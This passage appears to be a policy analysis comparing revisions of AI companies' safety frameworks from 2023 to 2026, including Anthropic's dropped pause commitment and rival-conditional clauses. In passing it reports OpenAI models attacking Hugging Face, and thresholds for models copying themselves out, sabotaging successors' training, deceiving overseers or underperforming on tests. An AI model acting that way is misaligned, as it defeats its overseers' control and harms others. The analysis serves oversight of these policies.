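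OpenAI gave several reasons for removing persuasion from its framework. The company held that persuasion did not fit because the framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse after release. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide answers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an outside safety researcher who found the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive.

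Mowshowitz's objection is more specific. OpenAI now tracks only harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", and he thinks persuasion fails only this criterion. He argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of correcting the damage, so a harm that looks reversible might not be. His argument is stronger for the critical level, where OpenAI still has no threshold, than for the propaganda and scams that OpenAI mostly had in mind. Anthropic never had a threshold for persuasion, and explained in a footnote to its policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough.

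OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, saying that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Yet its old release rule depended on the medium level, since it required a model to score medium or below after safeguards. The new version requires a model at the high level to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. Goldman and Kahn's account leaves this out, saying that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones with precautions. Mowshowitz calls the change "a rather large retreat" in one sentence and "not a functional change" a few lines later, and both descriptions are defensible. The biggest change was in the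 proof required. Under the first version, OpenAI would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place and see whether the score had fallen. It now considers that method flawed, and has an internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, assess a written report on each safeguard. A report can cover more than a score, such as how quickly the company bans abusive users, but nobody outside can tell when a risk is "sufficiently" small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the blog AI Lab Watch, is favorable toward the direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

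#### Where the thresholds moved

Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had strengthened its biological and chemical thresholds, but the wording supports that judgment only in part. The 2025 text measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so OpenAI cannot argue that a model adds little because other recent AI systems already help as much. But under the old text, a model also reached the high level if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. That test now appears only at the critical level, where the threat must also be "highly dangerous". A model that helped an expert develop a less dangerous novel threat would therefore have been rated high in 2024 but might not be in 2026.

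OpenAI made its critical threshold for cyberattacks slightly easier to reach. A model used to qualify if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". It now has to do so only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. After OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an expert told Fortune that a plain reading of the threshold suggested that they had reached it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) also notes that the vague language could leave room for dispute. OpenAI did not give Fortune a direct answer.

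OpenAI raised its critical threshold for AI research considerably between 2023 and 2025. In the 2023 version, a model reached the threshold if it could conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result, or if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. The 2025 version requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress at five times the 2024 speed, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of model every four weeks. At that pace, about three generations would appear over three months before the second condition was clearly met. OpenAI presents that condition as a lagging sign and the superhuman agent as the early one, so the company should not be waiting for the second condition. But a model could do a great deal of unsupervised research without being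 superhuman at it.

#### What OpenAI's list left out

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test both its general models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". A model trained further on virology, for example, may show abilities that the general version does not, and someone who stole the weights could use those abilities. In *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called this promise the strongest vision for safety testing and wrote that no other company had made it, although public reports did not make clear whether OpenAI was keeping it.

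The 2025 text mentions fine-tuning in these tests only as an example of what may be suitable "if the weights will be released". OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models private, so it no longer promises tests with fine-tuning for those models. Adler pointed this out the day after publication, writing that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI's change log describes the change as "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, so someone who read only the log would have mistaken a narrower commitment for an improvement.

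OpenAI did carry out such tests where the narrowed promise still applied. Before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it fine-tuned a version for harmful uses to see whether it would reach the high level. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) reports 17 recommendations, limited to steps that OpenAI could complete in 14 working days.

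A full comparison shows more changes that OpenAI's list omits. In 2023 OpenAI committed to testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled, including during training. It now tests before each covered release, and during development only if its own forecasts justify it. Independent auditors were to check its test results and safeguards, as often as the company chose. It now works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants it, "when available and feasible". The framework no longer includes monthly risk reports to the board or "unknown unknowns", a standing category for dangers that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI did list its decision to replace planned safety drills, at least one a year, with continuous red-teaming.

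OpenAI's general defence is that it now releases models more often and needs automated tests that can keep up, with slower expert studies to check those tests. That would explain dropping a fixed schedule, but not why outside audits should depend on the company's own judgement.

#### What OpenAI strengthened

The first framework was vague about the safeguards a dangerous model would need, but the second describes them at length. It sets out security practices for any model at the high level, calls for evidence that each safeguard works, and covers some AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally. If a model reaches the high level for cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before using it internally on a large scale. Outsiders would otherwise have no way to see this danger. OpenAI also began studying whether models deliberately do badly on tests.

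Under the new text, OpenAI must halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is clearer than the old one and is the strictest promise in the document, but it might change before it applies, because OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

Adler said he was happy overall to see the framework updated and that updating it "wasn't strictly required". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also found it useful that companies share their methods, but told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their models approached it. Persuasion fits that description best, since the models were one level below the limit. The higher threshold for AI research fits less well, because OpenAI said in the new framework that none of its models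 had reached the critical level, and in January o3-mini had scored only medium for model autonomy, two levels below critical.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies parts that most frameworks share, including thresholds, protection of weights, limits on deployment and conditions for halting it. These parts make it possible to compare companies whose documents look quite different.

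Google DeepMind's framework became broader in its first two revisions. The original, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cyberattacks and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels for each threshold, a more regular procedure for approving safeguards, and an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. The same revision dropped the separate threshold for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself. In September 2025, version 3 added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

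Google DeepMind added a form of the persuasion category five months after OpenAI dropped its own. The two companies faced much the same market but disagreed about whether the risk belonged in a safety framework. That weakens the idea that persuasion cannot be handled in one.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, and would not release a high-risk one until safeguards had reduced the danger. In a footnote to its own framework, OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five criteria for choosing which risks to track, and Mowshowitz traces the requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" to Meta. A narrow definition in one company's framework can therefore lead another company to drop a risk category from its own.

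xAI made its promises firmer, from a low start. Its draft of February 2025 applied only to future models not yet in development, and the company said a finished policy would follow within three months. It arrived in August, about three months late. The final version has numerical limits, which few other frameworks do, but a number can be easy to meet. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI's condition for release was that the model lie less than half the time on a particular test of honesty.

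### Promises with no threshold

Safety frameworks leave a lot to judgement, but under a flat prohibition the company commits not to do or allow something, regardless of any test result or threshold. This is the closest thing in this field to a red line, and outsiders can usually see when a company removes one.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. On 10 January it published a rewritten policy that omitted those words but still prohibited using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI first said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It then added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software.

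OpenAI's stated wish for simpler language explains why the policy became shorter, but not why it permits more. The DARPA example is a use that most people would accept and that the old wording may well have forbidden, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have allowed it too. By removing the ban altogether, OpenAI also allowed military work unrelated to defending software, as long as the work didn't involve weapons or injury.

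Google's prohibition was older. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the same day it published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the new principles in a joint post. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should be in front, and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

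Google replaced a short list of things it would not do with a standard that it applies itself. Some weapons are lawful, so a promise to respect international law permits work that the old pledge ruled out. The competition that Hassabis and Manyika described may or may not have caused the change.

These two cases bear only indirectly on the claim about catastrophe. A targeting system for an army, or a tool for watching a population, is unlikely to destroy the company that sells it, so fear of disaster would not have enforced either pledge. The pledges depended mostly on the opinion of staff and the public. The cases are also evidence against the suggestion that frameworks erode only because they are complicated, since Google dropped its pledge after about seven years even though it was simple and well known.

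### The changes by type and direction

| Document | Change | Type | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | Testing interval from three to six months | Longer interval | Looser | Avoids rushed tests |
| RSP, by 2.2 | Informal forecasts replace the sixfold margin | Duty turned into an aim | Looser | Margin could not be predicted with confidence |
| RSP, by 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers states that target Anthropic | Lowered safeguard | Looser | Model would add little to what they can do |
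| RSP, by 2.2 | Cyberattacks under assessment, with no threshold | Removed risk category | Looser | Right threshold unclear |
| RSP, by 2.2 | Anthropic must show that a model is below the threshold | Tightening | Tighter | Lessons from the first year |
| RSP 2.1 (March 2025) | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split | Tightening | Mostly tighter | Clarification |
| RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Lowered safeguard | Looser | Called minor; stronger protection to come at higher levels |
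| Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Persuasion dropped | Removed risk category | Looser | Outside the definition of severe harm |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research | Removed risk category | Looser | Full study needs classified information |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | "Sufficiently minimize" replaces a medium score | Duty made a matter of judgement | Looser in proof | Old method flawed |
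| Preparedness Framework 2 | Critical level for AI research | Raised threshold | Looser | Self-improvement is a distinct risk |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Tests of fine-tuned versions narrowed | Duty turned into an aim | Looser | Described as more detail |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Outside audits made discretionary | Duty turned into an aim | Looser | None in the change log |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | Safeguards for some internal uses | Tightening | Tighter | Models becoming more capable |
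| Frontier Safety Framework 2 and 3 (2025) | Deception and manipulation added | Tightening | Tighter | Wider range of severe risks |
| xAI framework (August 2025) | Numerical limits for release | Tightening | Tighter, from a low base | Completes the draft |
| OpenAI usage policies (January 2024) | Ban on military use removed | Removed prohibition | Looser | Simpler rules; some security work fits its mission |
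| Google AI principles (February 2025) | Pledge on weapons and surveillance removed | Removed prohibition | Looser | Democracies should lead in AI |

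## Promises that depend on what rivals do

Since 2023 Anthropic's safety commitments have allowed it to lower its safeguards because of what a competitor does. By April 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some of their promises depend on what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause. Its main reason was that pausing alone might leave the world less safe.

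### Rival clauses before 2026

The first RSP, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In the policy's example, which Williams and Freund quote, a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. A rival merely selling a dangerous model with weak filters would not have qualified.

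Version 2.0 set a much lower bar in October 2024. A new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised that it would also then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. As Williams and Freund point out, the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

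The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists eleven notable changes made in version 2.0 but omits the wider clause, so few readers would have noticed it. In the same entry, the company describes itself as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

When OpenAI announced its rewritten Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

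The duty to announce is the most useful condition for outsiders, because the other three depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement. The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but the least careful company determines that level. If a rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet this condition.

Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its February 2025 framework, saying that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Meta's framework depends on rivals less visibly. Meta treats a model as a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor already sells a comparable model, Meta's new model may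 not uniquely enable anything, so a rival's release could take Meta's model out of the critical category without Meta invoking any exception.

The public might not learn of every adjustment. OpenAI promised to announce any it made, but Google DeepMind made no such promise. Meta might have nothing to announce, because its threshold would no longer apply.

### What Anthropic removed and kept in version 3.0

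Until version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. That wording implied a pause whenever the safeguards fell short, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed it.

People disagree about how firm the promise was. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also refers to "implied unilateral commitments", although he calls the move away from them the biggest change in the new policy. Others think the commitment was stronger than Anthropic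 now suggests. The 2023 policy largely supports them, because it set out step by step when training would stop and what would allow it to resume.

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did, with filters at least as robust as its first ones. A higher threshold covers models that could help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For those models, Anthropic promised protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. These are real commitments, but Anthropic had already taken on much of the burden of meeting them. It said in its announcement that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

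Anthropic turned its promise of stronger security for later models into a recommendation. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights on five levels, the fourth of which would protect against theft by state-level attackers. This level was roughly the ASL-4 security standard in Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic now recommends it to the whole industry for models that could help create novel weapons or automate AI research, but says of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

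For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of work it will do. It will run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its red-teaming and publish the findings. The industry recommendation is that each developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's models or stealing their weights. Anthropic could complete its own plan without being able to make that argument.

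Version 3.0 also dropped the lists of safeguards for levels well beyond current models, which Anthropic now considered "overly rigid". Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with the references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for either removal. It added a category for sabotage, which covers models with enough access inside a company to corrupt the training or testing of their successors.

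### What Anthropic added

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Unlike system cards, which describe individual models, a Risk Report must assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic promised to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

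The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve a report, but if Anthropic relies heavily on that last argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. This process demands more than the old footnote did, but it does not include a pause. Version 3.0 required outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic had removed information important for judging the risk.

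The second addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable and "not hard commitments". The company says it will try to avoid weakening a goal simply because it cannot meet it. One goal was to get better than all the outsiders it paid at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes run between April and September. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can lead a company to do the work, although Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome.

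Appendix A, the third addition, says when Anthropic will still delay a model because of what competitors are doing. The two duties to delay apply only to highly capable models:

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Its duty to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
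| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| At least one of them has such a model and cannot make that argument | None |
| The evidence is unclear | None |

The appendix states the rules in the first two rows, and the last two rows follow from what it omits. Anthropic separately promises to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

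Anthropic's revised safety policy does not require it to delay a dangerous model unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its close competitors are careful. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the policy as saying that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The actual text gives the company more freedom, because it can proceed even if no rival has released anything.

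As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would produce similar results if every company could see what the others were doing. Because much of that work is private, the starting point will often determine how strong the safeguards are.

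### The removed threshold for AI research

One of the limits Anthropic removed was close to taking effect. Version 2.2 had two research thresholds, and a model would cross the lower one when it could automate an entry-level researcher's work. Version 2.2 then required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels.

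On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both research thresholds with a single one, set at the level of the higher of the two. A model would meet it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

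The immediate loss was smaller than the timing suggests. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports, like the one for Opus 4.6, for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and Risk Reports continue much of that work. But the removed duty set a limit that Risk Reports do not. It required Anthropic to explain in an affirmative case how it had made the risk acceptable, whereas in a Risk Report the company can find a high risk and still justify going ahead.

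### Versions 3.1 to 3.4 and the threshold in November

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified two points that readers had raised. Anthropic confirmed that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and explained that the research threshold referred to doubling the rate of AI progress, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, multiplying effective compute by 9. At double the rate of progress, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 81 in a year. A model would also reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

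Version 3.2, later in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. This was a useful tightening because people other than the company's executives could now start a review. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it by replacing the scarce expertise such a project would otherwise need, such as that of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The earlier wording, "significantly help", left more room to argue that a model had or had not reached the threshold.

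Two changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, make the research threshold harder to reach than it was in version 3.1. In April, progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. By July, it also had to be twice the fastest pace observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic also had to find that the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas "could" had previously been enough. There is a good technical case for the first change, because a measured baseline is easier to check than an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revised threshold among the changes since the previous report.

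Smaller edits strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it promises the full text to at least 200 employees, while version 3.0 had promised it to all staff with regular clearance. Those staff now receive a lightly redacted copy. Appendix A also says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover, but this only states an attitude, so nobody could show that the company had broken it.

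In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the raised research threshold. METR also found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

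Five days after METR's review, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale. It had previously told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new filing, in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think its current models showed that it had met the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the new filing, it says that the model probably falls short but that the assessment is uncertain. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP on the eve of its stock-market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

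Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold back a model at this level until it had security against state-level thieves. By November 2026 the company expected to build such models, so the promise it dropped in February could have begun to constrain it within a year. Under version 3.4, it had to delay only if it had a clear lead or if all its close competitors were demonstrably careful. A clear lead seems unlikely, since Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei describes the leading American companies as often only a few months apart. In November, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, though the policy did not require it to.

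The episode also supports one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Once the consequences were lighter, Anthropic made the declaration based on forecasts, before it thought any current model required it. One case cannot show that the lighter consequences were the reason, but an early declaration is what one would expect if the old incentive had been real.

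### The argument against pausing alone

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic gives its main argument in a few sentences. It has four steps:

1. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe depends on the actions of several developers.
2. If one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful ones will set the pace.
3. The developer that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
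4. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe, so Anthropic should not promise one regardless of what others do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company did not feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

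The first step is true, but it applies more to misuse and theft than to loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose the least guarded capable model, and a spy agency can steal from the least secure company. If one developer is careless, another's filters or security may therefore achieve little. But each company's own models can escape or cause damage whatever its rivals do. So the argument gives a stronger reason to relax protection against misuse and theft than to relax control over a company's own models.

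Anthropic's choices follow this logic only in part. Consistent with that logic, it made security against state attackers conditional on rivals, but it kept its filters against weapons-related use unconditional. It also stopped promising to show that its own automated research would be safe, although the danger from such research depends less on rivals. These choices fit the cost of the safeguards better than they fit the argument about rivals. Anthropic already had the filters and could afford them, while the measures it made conditional were expensive or did not yet exist.

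Whether the second step holds depends on the length of the pause. Amodei says six weeks is already a substantial delay in this industry, so a company that paused for a year or more could well lose its place at the frontier, but one that paused briefly might keep it. The step also assumes that rivals and governments would carry on as before. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act on the collective problem, in which case pausing might slow more than one company.

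On the third step, Anthropic has a reasonable case that a company can study the dangers of the most capable models more easily if it has them. But the argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and every developer can believe that about itself. If all of them accept the argument, none will stop, and each will see the others' refusal to stop as proof that it was right.

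Even if the first three steps hold, they support only an exception for cases where a rival has gone ahead, which Anthropic's 2024 footnote already contained. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The argument about rivals therefore does not by itself explain why the company removed the general promise before it needed the exception.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. One was that test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results could not show that the risk was high either. Even an extensive laboratory trial was inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This ambiguity weakened the public case for other companies and governments to act.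 Another reason was that governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped and had come to prioritize competitiveness.

The remaining reason was that one company might be unable to build the promised safeguards alone. RAND describes its fifth level of security, against the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible", and says it will probably require help from national security agencies. If a safeguard is impossible for one company, a promise to pause until it is ready becomes a promise to stop indefinitely, even if all rivals behave well. Anthropic could have defined the future levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It decided instead to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

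According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky also stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took and says that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". They reply that if only strong regulation can solve the collective problem, Anthropic should do more to obtain it. In March 2026 they thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for, though they recognised that the political climate was difficult.

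By the end of the year Amodei was asking for much stronger rules. He proposed a law that would let the authorities block training when a model's abilities had outrun its safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Critics could apply that argument to Anthropic's own decision in February. In his November essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely.

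One of his proposals gives a rough measure of how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same. The law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait on its own. The difference may be partly due to caution in a first trial, but it also fits a company that will accept a short delay alone and a longer one only if its rivals must wait too.

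### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but said it had still broken them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that dropping them makes it harder to trust Anthropic in future and harder for developers to coordinate with each other and with governments. He accepts that the original promises may have been a mistake, but thinks withdrawing them still hurts a company, even if it has a good reason and they were never hard commitments.

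His objection matters for the collective problem that Anthropic describes. Developers could solve part of it by agreeing that each will hold back if the others do, but this works only if they believe one another. A company that withdraws a promise when it becomes burdensome gives its rivals a reason to doubt its later ones, including the conditional promises in Appendix A. Mowshowitz reports that many observers now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

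Anthropic can reply that the footnote had been public since 2024, so nobody should have relied on an unconditional pause. That defence would be stronger if the company had drawn attention to the footnote. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic gave the impression the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. The promise also brought benefits. Anthropic itself credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and helping to inform early AI laws.

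Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote when the time came, which would have given it a reason to claim that its model added little risk even when that was untrue. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They also say they were less troubled than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

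Their verdict on the policy is reasonable, but if well-informed observers already doubted that Anthropic would pause, the older promise restrained the company less than its wording suggested. Williams and Freund still see a loss. They argue that releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report that admits to high risk and justifies the release will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

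They suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These would have been a small burden compared with a pause. The danger of falling behind does not easily explain why Anthropic left them out, because none would have required it to pause.

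The dispute continued into the autumn. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cited version 3.0 as one reason to doubt what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that he said showed its commitment to its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had required substantial sacrifices. They are evidence of how Anthropic generally behaves, but they do not restore the promise it withdrew.

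### Which version of the claim this supports

Anthropic says it would keep the limit it dropped in 2026 only if other developers kept comparable ones. This is strong evidence against the unconditional version of the claim, especially because Anthropic had made the firmest promise and was close enough to the limit for it to matter. If pausing alone makes catastrophe more likely, a developer that fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to keep going, so the fear that was supposed to enforce the limit works against it.

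The rival-dependent version fits better, but not perfectly. Under it, a developer drops a limit only after a competitor has gone ahead, whereas Anthropic gave up its general promise when, by its own description, no competitor had yet done so in the way it feared. Anthropic acted on what it expected rivals to do. A limit that depends on such expectations is more fragile than one that depends on rivals' conduct, because a developer can drop it while all its rivals are still complying.

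Appendix A keeps part of the conditional bargain, since Anthropic must still delay a highly capable model if all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe. That duty takes effect only if the competitors show Anthropic strong evidence about their private work, and the policy gives them no particular reason to do so.

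## Checking releases against the promised tests and documents

A company can leave its safety framework unchanged and still not follow it. To check, a reader has to compare the framework with what the company did each time it released a model. Much of this work involves only checking dates and reading the promise carefully.

### How to run the check

Checking a release requires the date the public could first use the model, the date the company published its system card, and the exact wording of the promise then in force. The delay is the time from the first date to the second, and whether it broke the promise depends on the wording.

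Companies sometimes open a model to the public before they announce it. The software developer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had been available for public testing for two weeks under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Promises are often narrower than people remember. The White House commitments called for reports only on models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and they set no deadline.

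If a company publishes a card late, people can use the model before they can read about its tests. If it never publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran any. It is more serious for a company to skip a promised test or release a model that failed one.

A failure to run promised tests or add safeguards is better evidence than a late report about whether fear of catastrophe makes developers keep their promises. A developer that fears disaster has a reason to run the tests and put the safeguards in place. But if it has tested a model properly, publishing the results three weeks late barely changes the chance of a disaster, so that fear gives it no special reason to be punctual.

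### Late and missing documents in 2025

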